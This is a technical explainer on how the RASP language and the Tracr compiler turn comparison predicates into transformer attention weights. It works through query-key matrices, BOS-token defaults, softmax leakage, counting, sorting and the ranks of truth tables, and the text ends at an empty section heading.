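# Compiling comparisons into attention with RASP and Tracr, and how trained transformers compare values instead

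## Attention scores and the RASP select operation

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It passes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in small examples, single letters) through a stack of attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention layers move information from one position in the sequence to another, while MLPs work on each position separately. How much information an attention layer moves between two positions depends on how the value at the position that receives information (the query position) compares with the value at a position that could supply it (a key position).

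In a trained transformer, gradient descent finds the weights that carry out this comparison, and it can be hard to work out afterwards what they compare. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing language, a small programming language in which the programmer writes the comparison instead. The programmer writes it as a predicate, a yes-or-no test on a pair of values, such as "equal to" or "less than".

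Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) then built Tracr, a compiler that computes the weights of a standard transformer directly from a RASP program, without training. They wanted models with a known mechanism because researchers who explain how a trained network works usually have nothing to check their explanation against. With a compiled model, they can check it against the program.

Researchers still use RASP and Tracr. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compiles RASP programs into transformers for interpretability work, while *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates transformers into programs in a dialect of RASP.

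### The residual stream and the attention score

A transformer keeps one vector for each position. At the input, that vector encodes the token and, in the models discussed here, its place in the sequence. Each layer reads the vectors through a linear projection, computes a result and adds it back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers. The stream itself does no processing, and what one layer writes to it stays available to every later layer unless some layer deletes it. Because the vectors have many dimensions, they can hold different information in different subspaces. For example, the token can be stored in one block of dimensions and the position in another, so that a later layer can read one without reading the other.

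An attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. A head multiplies the stream vector $x$ at every position by three matrices. The products are a query $xW_Q$, a key $xW_K$ and a value $xW_V$. The query and the key serve only to fix how strongly one position draws on another, and the value carries what actually moves. For a query position with vector $x_q$ and a key position with vector $x_k$, the attention score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$ (the head's key dimension):

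$$s(x_q,x_k)=\frac{(x_qW_Q)(x_kW_K)^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}=x_q\,W_{QK}\,x_k^T,\qquad W_{QK}=\frac{W_QW_K^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ has one row and one column for every dimension of the stream. The head's scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through this matrix, so two heads with quite different $W_Q$ and $W_K$ attend identically if they have the same $W_{QK}$. The vectors here are rows, as Lindner and colleagues write them. Elhage and colleagues use columns and write this matrix as $W_Q^TW_K$, without the scaling factor.

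Mathematicians call an expression of this form bilinear, meaning that it is linear in $x_q$ when $x_k$ stays fixed, and the other way round. Written out, it is a sum over pairs of dimensions:

$$s(x_q,x_k)=\sum_i\sum_j x_q[i]\;W_{QK}[i,j]\;x_k[j].$$

Each entry $W_{QK}[i,j]$ is thus the amount that the score gains when dimension $i$ is 1 at the query position and dimension $j$ is 1 at the key position. Take a stream with only two dimensions, where the first is 1 at vowels and the second is 1 at consonants, and let

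$$W_{QK}=\begin{bmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The score is 3 when the query position holds a vowel and the key position holds a consonant, 1 when the query position holds a consonant and the key position holds a vowel, and 0 when both are vowels or both are consonants. The matrix need not be symmetric, so it matters which position is the query.

The same expansion works on large trained models. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split the stream at both positions into a sum of features and write each score as a sum of terms, one for each pair of query-side and key-side features. They note that with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding token positions, the score also depends on information outside the stream, because the embeddings change the linear maps from position to position.

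Scores can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns the scores that one query position gives to all key positions into weights:

$$A_{qk}=\frac{e^{s(x_q,x_k)}}{\sum_{k'}e^{s(x_q,x_{k'})}}.$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Every weight is positive, and the weights for one query position sum to one. Adding the same constant to all the scores multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the weights depend only on the differences between scores. Kamath and colleagues describe the result as a competition, in which the weight a position receives depends on the scores of all the others as well as its own.

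The head then averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the stream at the query position. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head therefore has two independent parts. $W_{QK}$ determines which positions the head reads from, and the product of $W_V$ and $W_O$ determines what information it copies and where in the stream that information is written.

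### RASP's variables and operations

Finite automata already served as an abstract machine for reasoning about what recurrent neural networks can compute, and Weiss and colleagues designed RASP to do the same for transformers. RASP has two kinds of object. The first is the s-op, short for sequence operator, a function that takes the input and returns a sequence of the same length. Two s-ops are built in. `tokens` returns the input itself, and `indices` returns the positions, counted from zero, so `indices("hi")` is [0, 1]. A constant counts as an s-op that returns the same value at every position.

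Elementwise operations build new s-ops one position at a time. For example, `(indices + 1)("hi")` is [1, 2], and `tokens if indices % 2 == 0 else "-"` turns "hello" into "h-l-o". These operations represent the MLP layers, and RASP puts no real restriction on them because a wide enough MLP can approximate practically any function.

Information moves between positions only through `select` and `aggregate`. `select` takes two s-ops, one as keys and one as queries, and a predicate. It returns a selector, which is a square table with a yes or no for every pair of positions. `aggregate` takes a selector and another s-op and, for each query position, averages the s-op's values at the positions marked yes. If exactly one position is marked yes, `aggregate` returns that position's value unchanged, so a program can copy values that can't be averaged, such as letters. If no position is marked yes, it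 returns a default value, usually 0.

The yes or no for a pair depends only on the two values in that pair, so whether position 2 selects position 5 cannot depend on the value at position 7. An attention score has the same limitation because it is a function of $x_q$ and $x_k$ alone. This limitation is the main sense in which RASP has "restricted access". RASP also has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

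Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, set out the correspondence with the network, which they call a rough one:

| RASP | Transformer |
|---|---|
| s-op | vectors in the residual stream |
| elementwise operation | MLP |
| selector | attention matrix |
| `select` followed by `aggregate` | attention head |

### Rows, columns and the order of arguments

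From here on, `select(keys, queries, predicate)` always takes the keys first, and the predicate reads "key compared with query". Rows of a selector belong to queries and columns to keys. So `select(indices, indices, <)` marks the pairs in which the key's position is less than the query's, and on "hey" it gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}F&F&F\\T&F&F\\T&T&F\end{bmatrix},$$

where each position selects the positions strictly before it. To pick out only the position immediately before, one shifts the queries: `select(indices, indices - 1, ==)`.

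Published sources do not follow a single convention. An informal definition early in the RASP paper reverses the row and column indices used in the paper's own worked examples, and Lindner and colleagues put the query first in one of their appendices. Swapping the two roles by mistake turns "earlier" into "later" when the comparison is "less than", but only confuses the roles when it is "equal to". A web tutorial that shares the RASP paper's title, *Thinking Like Transformers*, uses the layout adopted here (columns for input positions, rows for output positions), but its Python version of the language sums the selected values by default, whereas RASP averages them.

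In an example from Lindner and colleagues, the program `select(indices, [1, 0, 2], <)` runs on the input "abc" and compares the keys 0, 1 and 2 with the queries 1, 0 and 2. An aggregate operation then applies the resulting selector to the values [10, 20, 30].

| | key 0 | key 1 | key 2 | aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| query 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| query 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 |

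In the first row, only key 0 is less than 1, so the output is 10. In the second row, no key is less than 0, so the row selects nothing and the output is the default. In the third row, keys 0 and 1 are both less than 2, so the output is the average of 10 and 20.

### Counting with averages

The `aggregate` operation can only produce averages, but many programs need a count. For this, RASP provides `selector_width`, which returns the number of positions that a selector picks for each query. Applied to `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` on "hello", it gives [1, 1, 2, 2, 1], the number of times each letter occurs.

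Weiss and colleagues define the operation in terms of the others, using a trick that recurs throughout the compiled models. Suppose the input begins with a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, as in "§aba". For the first "a", the equality selector picks both copies of "a". The program extends the selector to include the BOS token at position 0, then aggregates a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else. The result is 1/3, the average over three positions, one of which holds a 1. An elementwise step inverts this to 3 and subtracts 1 for the BOS token, which leaves the right count, 2. This works for any count because the average is always 1 divided by the number of positions the head attends to. Without a BOS token, position 0 holds an ordinary letter that the original selector may already have picked, so the program needs a second selector to check.

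The length of the input comes out in the same way. A selector that picks everything, aggregated over the same sequence of a single 1 and otherwise zeros, gives 1/5 at every position of "abcde", and the inverse is 5. With the length in hand, reversing a string takes three lines:

```
opp_index = length - indices - 1
flip = select(indices, opp_index, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On "abcde", `opp_index` is [4, 3, 2, 1, 0], so the first position selects the last one and copies its "e". This program needs two layers with one head each, because the second head cannot compare positions with `opp_index` until the first has computed the length. Weiss and colleagues could derive layer and head counts from any RASP program, and they trained transformers of the predicted sizes to test the predictions. They did not cover how to turn a program into concrete weights.

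### From a selector to a softmax

That step is harder than the correspondence between selectors and attention suggests. If the head's scores equal the selector's entries, 1 for yes and 0 for no, the first row in the "abc" example has scores of 1, 0 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so the two unselected positions still contribute to the average. Multiplying all the scores by a large factor before the softmax reduces that contribution. The table compares the intended outputs with what an attention head would produce at factors of 1 and 10.

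| | intended | scores 0 and 1 | scores 0 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| query 1 | 10 | 16.4 | 10.0 |
| query 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| query 2 | 15 | 17.3 | 15.0 |

A factor of 10 is enough to fix the first and third rows, but no factor fixes the second. Its scores are all zero and stay zero under any multiplier, so the softmax gives the three positions equal weight and the head returns their average, 20. The softmax produces the same weights when no position is selected as when every position is. Rows with no selected positions are common in ordinary programs. For example, the selector for "one position before" always leaves its first row empty, because nothing comes before the first token.

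The third row was correct only because its two selected positions had exactly the same score. If the scores had been 2 and 1, the first position would have received about 2.7 times the weight of the second at a factor of 1, and about 22,000 times at a factor of 10, where the head would have returned 10 instead of 15. A large factor suppresses the unselected positions but also magnifies any difference among the selected ones, so a compiler has to find a matrix $W_{QK}$ that gives all selected positions in a row the same score and all unselected positions a clearly lower one. If a row has no selected positions, the compiler also has to direct its weight to a position where it does no harm. Tracr requires a BOS token at the start of every input for this purpose.

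## How Tracr turns a predicate into a query-key matrix

Tracr assigns a separate dimension of the residual stream to each value a variable can take. A predicate on two variables is then a finite table of true/false entries, which the compiler can write directly into the weights of an attention head.

Lindner and colleagues divide the compilation into six steps. Tracr traces the program into a graph with one node per operation, then works out which values each s-op can take. It translates each node separately into an attention head or an MLP, assigns these blocks to layers, joins them into one model, and writes out the weight matrices. Until the last step, it works in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension has a label such as `tokens:3`.

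A small program is enough to follow a predicate through these steps. For each token, it computes what fraction of the smaller tokens in the input are 1s:

```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)
is_one = 1 if tokens == 1 else 0
frac = aggregate(smaller, is_one)
```

The vocabulary is {1, 2, 3} and the maximum length is 3. In the input 3 1 2, two tokens are smaller than 3, and one of them is a 1, so the output at 3 is 1/2. No token is smaller than 1, so the output there is the default, 0. The only token smaller than 2 is the 1, so the output at 2 is 1.

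### Listing the possible values

The user gives Tracr a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so each s-op has a finite number of possible values. Tracr can list these values by working through the graph from the inputs to the output.

| s-op | values that Tracr lists |
|---|---|
| `tokens` | the vocabulary |
| `indices` | 0 up to the maximum length minus 1 |
| `selector_width` | 0 up to the maximum length |
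| elementwise operation on one s-op | the function's result for each of that s-op's values |
| elementwise operation on two s-ops | the function's result for every pair of their values |
| `aggregate` that copies values | the values of the s-op it copies |

When Tracr lists the possible values of a combination of two s-ops, it ignores any connection between them. If each token is 0 or 1, `tokens + 1` is 1 or 2, and adding it to itself can only give 2 or 4. Tracr also pairs the 1 with the 2, so it lists 3 as well. In the string-reversal program from the previous section, `opp_index` is `length - indices - 1`. With a maximum length of 5, Tracr lists ten values for it, from −5 to 4, although only 0 to 4 occur.

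Such extra values do little harm, since each only adds a dimension that always holds 0. Lindner and colleagues therefore aim for a superset of the values that occur, but Tracr's list can be incomplete for averages. Tracr can only average s-ops whose values are 0 and 1, and for up to three positions it lists the results 0, 1, 1/2 and 1/3. This omits 2/3, the average of two 1s and a 0. The aggregate still works, because a single dimension can hold any number, but a later elementwise step that reads the average may give the wrong result at 2/3.

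Once it has the lists, Tracr reserves one dimension for each possible value of an s-op with a categorical encoding. At each position, the dimension for the s-op's value at that position holds 1 and the others hold 0 (a one-hot vector). An s-op with a numerical encoding gets a single dimension, which holds the number itself. `tokens` and `indices` always use the categorical encoding.

The example needs 11 dimensions. Three are for the tokens 1, 2 and 3, two for the BOS token and a padding token that fills short inputs, and three for the positions 0, 1 and 2. The numerical s-ops `is_one` and `frac` take one each. The last dimension, labelled `one`, holds the constant 1 at every position. No two s-ops share a dimension, so no block overwrites another's output.

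### The truth-table matrix

To translate `smaller`, Tracr takes every possible query value with every possible key value, evaluates the predicate on the pair and writes 1 for yes and 0 for no. The result is the truth-table matrix $W$:

| | key 1 | key 2 | key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| query 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| query 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This table has a row for each query *value*, whereas a selector has a row for each query *position*. Tracr computes the table once, before it has seen any input. When the model runs, the one-hot vectors look up the right entries. If the query position holds the token 3, the token part of $x_q$ is [0, 0, 1], and if the key position holds the token 1, the token part of $x_k$ is [1, 0, 0]. In the double sum for the attention score, every term with a 0 in it vanishes, which leaves only the entry in row 3, column 1:

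$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&1&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{bmatrix}=1.$$

This works for any yes-or-no function of two values, even one with no pattern. It also gives all selected positions in a row the same score, as required, because every yes in the table is the same number.

`select` takes the keys first, but the Tracr routine that fills the matrix takes the query first, so Tracr has to swap the two arguments. Without the swap, the table for "equal to" would stay the same, but "less than" would become "greater than", so query 1 would select 2 and 3, and query 3 would select nothing.

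### The BOS term

The row for query 1 contains only zeros, so on the input 3 1 2 the head would return 1/3 for the token 1 instead of the 0 that the program specifies. The value 1/3 is the fraction of 1s in the whole input.

Tracr prevents this by adding a second matrix, $W_{BOS}$, with a single non-zero entry $c$. The entry lies in the row for the constant dimension `one` and the column for the BOS token. Every query position holds a 1 in `one`, so every query gives the BOS position the same extra score, whatever its own value. Lindner and colleagues fix this strength at $c=1/2$ for ordinary selectors. Tracr then multiplies everything by the inverse temperature, which is 100 by default:

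$$W_{QK}=100\,(W+W_{BOS}).$$

For the example, the part of $W_{QK}$ that the head uses is

| | key 1 | key 2 | key 3 | key BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| query 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| query 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| query 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| query BOS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `one` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

A query position with the token 3 has a 1 in two of these dimensions, `tokens:3` and `one`, so its scores are the sum of those two rows: 100, 100, 0 and 50. In general, a selected position scores 100, the BOS position scores 50 and any other position scores 0. The selected positions therefore take nearly all the attention weight, and the BOS token takes it if the query selects no positions.

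Any strength between 0 and 1 would put the scores in this order. With strength $c$, selected positions score $100(1-c)$ above the BOS token, and the BOS token scores $100c$ above unselected positions. A strength of 1/2 maximizes the smaller of these two gaps.

When a head attends to the BOS token, it has to return the default output. The matrix $W_VW_O$, which determines what the head copies, therefore maps the BOS dimension to that default. Tracr only supports a default of 0 for numerical aggregates and "no value" (all dimensions left at 0) for categorical ones. In both cases the head adds nothing to the residual stream, provided that the BOS position holds no values of other s-ops. Tracr's other blocks also rely on this condition. The position embedding meets it by giving the BOS token no index, so the first ordinary token has index 0.

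The BOS token is at the start of the input, so the construction also works with a causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones. Tracr can compile a program with or without this mask, but the mask can change the output. On the input 3 1 2, the mask would let the token 3 attend only to the BOS token and itself. There would be no smaller token for it to select, so its output would be 0 instead of the 1/2 that the unmasked model gives.

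### The scores and weights on BOS 3 1 2

Without a mask, the compiled head computes these scores:

| | BOS | key 3 | key 1 | key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| query BOS | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| query 3 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| query 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| query 2 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The columns now follow the order of the input, while the columns of the truth table follow the order of the vocabulary. The softmax turns the scores of the three ordinary tokens into the following weights:

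| | BOS | key 3 | key 1 | key 2 | `frac` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| query 3 | 9.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| query 1 | 1.0 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| query 2 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.0 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.0 |

The outputs match the program's 1/2, 0 and 1 almost exactly. The small error comes from attention weight on positions outside the selector. An unselected key scores 100 below a selected one, so it receives $e^{-100}$ (about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴) times as much weight. The BOS token scores only 50 below, so it receives $e^{-50}$ (about 1.9 × 10⁻²²) times as much. In rows that select something, the BOS token therefore accounts for nearly all the weight outside the selector and pulls the average very slightly towards the default.

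For an inverse temperature $\beta$ and an input of $n$ ordinary tokens, of which a query selects $w$, the total leak is

$$\frac{e^{\beta/2}+n-w}{w\,e^{\beta}+e^{\beta/2}+n-w}\approx\frac{e^{-\beta/2}}{w}\quad(w\ge 1),\qquad \frac{n}{e^{\beta/2}+n}\approx n\,e^{-\beta/2}\quad(w=0).$$

The approximations hold when $\beta$ is large. For the example, the exact values are

| inverse temperature | query 3 | query 1 | query 2 |
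|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.0034 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 100 | 9.6 × 10⁻²³ | 5.8 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |

In an empty row, the leak grows with the length of the input, so a factor of 10 looks good enough for three tokens but not for 1,000. With 1,000 tokens, a factor of 10 would put 87% of the row's weight on tokens that the program didn't select. A factor of 100 would put only a fraction of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ there. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so adding an error that small to a number like 0.5 doesn't change it.

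### Splitting the matrix into query and key weights

A standard transformer stores $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately, so in the last step Tracr embeds the small table in the full stream and factors it into those two matrices. In the example, the full $W_{QK}$ is 11 by 11, and all its entries are zero except the three 100s and the 50.

Many factorisations give the same product. One that always works puts the whole table into $W_Q$. Let $W_K$ copy the four dimensions for the keys 1, 2, 3 and BOS, and let $W_Q$ hold the table from above, multiplied by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to cancel the division in the attention score. Here $d_k=4$, so the factor is 2. A position with the token 3 then has the query

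$$x_qW_Q=\begin{bmatrix}200&200&0&100\end{bmatrix},$$

and a position with the token 1 has the key [1, 0, 0, 0]. Their dot product is 200, and dividing by 2 gives the score of 100. The query lists the (doubled) score for every possible key value, and the key picks one entry from that list. How few key dimensions a head could manage with depends on the rank of the table, which differs from one predicate to another.

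### Counting selected positions

For `selector_width`, Tracr reuses the same construction with a BOS strength of 1. The BOS token now scores 100, exactly as much as a selected position, so a query that selects $w$ positions divides its attention equally among $w+1$. The head reads the BOS dimension itself, which is 1 at the BOS position and 0 everywhere else, and so returns

$$\frac{1}{1+w}.$$

Weiss and colleagues derive the same fraction inside RASP, with `select` and `aggregate`. Tracr treats the operation as a primitive and compiles it directly into one attention head and one MLP. An empty row needs no special treatment, because the BOS token then receives all the attention weight and the fraction is 1.

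The MLP has to turn the fraction $x$ back into the count, $1/x-1$. An MLP with ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with 0 and leave others unchanged) can't compute this exactly for all $x$, but it only has to be right for the fractions that can occur. With a maximum length of 3, these are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Tracr fits a piecewise linear function to them. Neighbouring fractions get closer together as the count grows, from 1/6 apart for counts of 1 and 2 to about 0.0004 apart for counts of 49 and 50, so the MLP has to be more precise for longer inputs.

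For `smaller` on 3 1 2, the steps are

| | selected | weight on BOS | count |
|---|---|---|---|
| query 3 | 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| query 1 | none | 1 | 0 |
| query 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The number of smaller tokens is also the position a token should have after sorting, counted from zero. Lindner and colleagues use this for a program that sorts numbers without duplicates. With `smaller` defined as before, it needs only two more lines:

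```
target_pos = selector_width(smaller)
sort = aggregate(select(target_pos, indices, ==), tokens)
```

On 3 1 2, `target_pos` is [2, 0, 1]. A second attention head then moves the tokens. Position 0 attends to the key whose target is 0 and receives the token 1, position 1 receives the 2, and position 2 receives the 3. The paper's listing defines `smaller` with `<=`, although the text describes counting the smaller elements. With `<=`, each token's count would also include the token itself, so the targets would be 3, 1 and 2. Position 0 would then have no matching key, and the 3 would be missing from the output.

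Sorting also makes a mistake in the argument order easy to see. If the rows and columns of the first table were swapped, the head would count larger tokens instead of smaller ones. The targets would be 0, 2 and 1, and the model would sort in descending order. The second head, which tests whether positions and targets are equal, would not reveal the mistake.

The counting head also runs at the BOS position, where it attends only to the BOS token and returns 1, which the MLP converts to a count of 0. If that 0 stayed in the stream, the BOS position would have a target position of 0, just like the token 1. The query at position 0 would then give the BOS token a score of 150 (100 for the match plus the usual 50) and the token 1 a score of 100. The head would attend to the BOS token, and the smallest number would be missing from the sorted output. To prevent this, Tracr adds a unit to the MLP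 that subtracts the count written at the BOS position.

Duplicates cause a different problem because they get the same target. On 2 1 2, both 2s have one smaller token, so both get the target 1 and no token gets the target 2. Lindner and colleagues solve this by adding a small multiple of the position to each token before comparing. With a multiple of 0.1, the three tokens become 2.0, 1.1 and 2.2, and their targets are 1, 0 and 2. For a vocabulary of {1, 2, 3} and a maximum length of 3, the compared s-op has nine possible values instead of three, and the truth table grows from 9 entries to 81.

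### Why keys and queries must be categorical

Storing each number in a single dimension would save a lot of space, but Tracr refuses to compile a `select` whose keys or queries use the numerical encoding. The reason is the bilinear form of the attention score. If the query holds a number $q$ in one dimension and the key a number $k$ in another, and both positions also have the constant dimension, the most general score is

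$$s(q,k)=a\,qk+b\,q+c\,k+d$$

for some fixed numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. For any given query, this is a straight line in $k$. "Less than" needs query 3 to give the keys 1 and 2 the same score and the key 3 a lower one, and no straight line does that. "Equal to" needs query 2 to give the key 2 a higher score than both 1 and 3, which is just as impossible.

The formula $s=100(q-k)$ gives smaller keys higher scores, but it makes the head find the smallest token in the input instead of averaging over all tokens smaller than the query. For query 3, the keys 1, 2 and 3 get scores of 200, 100 and 0. The softmax puts practically all the weight on key 1, so the head returns 1 for `frac` instead of the program's 1/2. With one-hot vectors, each pair of values has its own entry in the matrix, so the scores don't have to be linear in the values.

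A head that averages numbers needs its values in the numerical encoding, because averaging one-hot vectors doesn't average the numbers they represent. If a head selects a 1 and a 2 and averages their one-hot vectors, the result is [1/2, 1/2, 0]. This doesn't encode any value, and 1.5 has no dimension of its own. A categorical `aggregate` therefore works only when all the positions a query selects hold the same value, as they do when it selects just one.

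Tracr rejects most unsupported programs before compiling them, including those with numerical keys or queries. It can't always detect beforehand that a program averages different categorical values, because the selected values may depend on the input. Such a program compiles without an error, but the compiled model then returns wrong outputs. Tracr provides a separate check that runs the RASP program on a given input and reports the problem if it occurs on that input.

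Before a program can compare the result of an average, an MLP has to convert it from a number to a one-hot vector. In the sorting program, the MLP that computes `target_pos` does this by turning 1/3 into the one-hot vector for 2. Lindner and colleagues explain how to rewrite any RASP program to fit Tracr's restrictions. They compiled programs for all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues describe, after changing a few of the programs.

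The categorical encoding needs a large truth table when there are many values. For a predicate that compares tokens, the number of entries is the square of the vocabulary size. The example needs only 9 entries, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-2's, would need 2.5 billion for a single predicate.

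## Equality, less-than and position as matrices

An attention head's key dimension, $d_k$, limits which predicates the head can compute. The query-key matrix is the product $W_Q W_K^T$, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ each have $d_k$ columns, so its rank cannot exceed $d_k$. The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a linear combination of the rest. A truth table of rank 50 therefore needs at least 50 key dimensions, however wide the residual stream is. Language models commonly have heads with 64 or 128 key dimensions and vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, so a comparison's truth table may have too high a rank to fit into one head.

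### The tables and their ranks

For four values, numbered 1 to 4, the truth-table matrices of three common predicates are

$$\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{equal to}}\quad
\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{less than}}\quad
\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{one before}}$$

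As before, rows are queries and columns are keys. The table for a fourth predicate, "always true", has a 1 in every entry. With $m$ values instead of four, the patterns continue in the same way:

| predicate on the key | truth-table matrix | rank |
|---|---|---|
| equal to the query | identity | $m$ |
| less than the query | triangle of 1s below the diagonal | $m-1$ |
| at most the query | the same triangle, with the diagonal | $m$ |
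| one before the query | identity shifted down by one row | $m-1$ |
| $d$ before the query | identity shifted down by $d$ rows | $m-d$ |
| equal to a fixed value | one column of 1s | 1 |
| always true | all 1s | 1 |

In the "less than" table, each row after the first has a 1 in a column where all the rows above it have 0, so it can't be a linear combination of them. Only the first row, which is all zeros, adds nothing to the rank. In the "always true" table, all rows are identical.

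Tracr's library of example programs (DeepMind, 2022) uses most of these tables. Its `shift_by` function moves a sequence along by a given offset, using the predicate `q == k + offset`, whose table is a shifted identity matrix. The library's pattern detector uses such shifts. To find "abc", it checks for a "c" at the current position, a "b" one position back and an "a" two positions back, with one attention head for each of the two shifts. On "abcabc", it returns true at the third and sixth positions. The library's function for counting a given token uses the predicate `k == token`, which ignores the query, so its table has rank 1.

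Tracr's BOS term adds 1 to each of these ranks, because its single entry lies in a row and a column that the table does not use. For the `smaller` selector from the previous section, which compares three token values, the total is 2 + 1 = 3. That section's factorisation used four key dimensions, one for each possible key including BOS, but three are enough. No query selects the key 3, so $W_K$ can map it to the zero vector and keep dimensions only for 1, 2 and BOS. Lindner and colleagues note that Tracr splits its matrices by hand and that a general matrix factorisation could give more efficient results.

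A table's rank is only an upper limit on the rank the head needs, since other scores can produce the same attention weights. The softmax depends only on differences between scores in the same row, so subtracting 1 from every entry of the "at most" table, and from its BOS entry, changes no attention weights. Selected keys then score 0 and unselected keys −1. The last row, which selects everything, becomes all zeros, and the rank falls from $m$ to $m-1$. The same subtraction turns "always true" into a matrix of zeros.

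Using the full number of dimensions works for any pattern. *Positional Attention* (2024) proves this for patterns over $n$ positions in which each query position picks exactly one key position. The proof uses the identity as the key matrix and a query matrix with a large number $T$ at each target and $-T$ everywhere else. As $T$ grows, the softmax comes as close to the pattern as desired. This construction ignores any regularity in the pattern, and equality is regular enough to need far fewer dimensions.

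### Equality in two dimensions

Suppose the values are whole numbers, and the head computes the score

$$s(q,k)=2qk-k^2=q^2-(q-k)^2.$$

For a given query, $q^2$ is a constant, which the softmax ignores. What remains is minus the squared distance between key and query, so the score is highest at $k=q$. For the values 1 to 4, the scores are

| | key 1 | key 2 | key 3 | key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
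| query 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −8 |
| query 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| query 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| query 4 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 |

The largest entry of each row lies on the diagonal, as in the identity matrix, but this matrix has rank 2 for any number of values. Each score is the dot product of two two-dimensional vectors, $(q, 1)$ for the query and $(2k, -k^2)$ for the key.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives exactly these vectors for table lookup. Each position $i$ holds an index $q_i$, and the head fetches the value stored at position $q_i$. *Transformers as Transducers* (2024) also uses this score for lookup and proves that the best key scores at least 1 higher than any other whole number. Both papers credit the technique to Barceló and colleagues.

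The previous section showed that numerically encoded keys cannot express equality, because the score is then a straight line in $k$. The quadratic score avoids this by adding $k^2$ as an input, which makes the score a parabola in $k$. *The Transformer Cookbook* puts $k^2$ into the position embedding. Tracr's one-hot vectors would need no extra input, because row $k$ of $W_K$ could contain $2k$ and $-k^2$, and row $q$ of $W_Q$ could contain $q$ and 1. The stream would still have one dimension per value, but the head would need only two.

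One key dimension would not be enough for three or more values. Each score would be the product of one number from the query and one from the key, so the highest score would always go to the key with the largest or smallest number, never to one in between.

The quadratic score handles repeated values correctly. If five positions hold the value $q$, they all score $q^2$ and share the attention equally. It differs from RASP's equality when no key matches, because attention then goes to the nearest key. *Transformers as Transducers* points out that a query beyond the last position, for example, returns the value at the last position. A BOS token can restore the default output if a third dimension is added. If queries are $(q, 1, q^2)$, ordinary keys are $(2k, -k^2, -1)$ and the BOS key is $(0, -\tfrac12, 0)$, an ordinary key scores $-(q-k)^2$ and the BOS token scores $-\tfrac12$. A matching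 key scores 0, which is above the BOS token's score, and a key that is off by one scores −1, which is below it. Equality with a default thus takes three dimensions for any number of values, compared with $m+1$ in Tracr.

"One position before" works the same way with $q-1$ in place of $q$, so the score is $2(q-1)k-k^2$. The query at the first position has no match, so it also needs the BOS key.

Percepta uses this score for a much more ambitious purpose. According to *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* on austegard.com, Percepta claimed in March 2026 to have compiled a program interpreter into a transformer's weights, with two-dimensional heads that read memory addresses. *How Transformer Weights Become a Computer*, an interactive explainer of that work, gives the query for address $i$ as $(i, 1)$ and the key for address $j$ as $(2j, -j^2)$. These keys lie on a parabola, so a program can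 find the highest-scoring one by a geometric search instead of comparing the query with every key. Writing to an address already in use creates a second key with the same two numbers. The two keys would tie and the head would average the old and new contents, so the key also has to include something that favours later positions.

### The precision limit of the quadratic score

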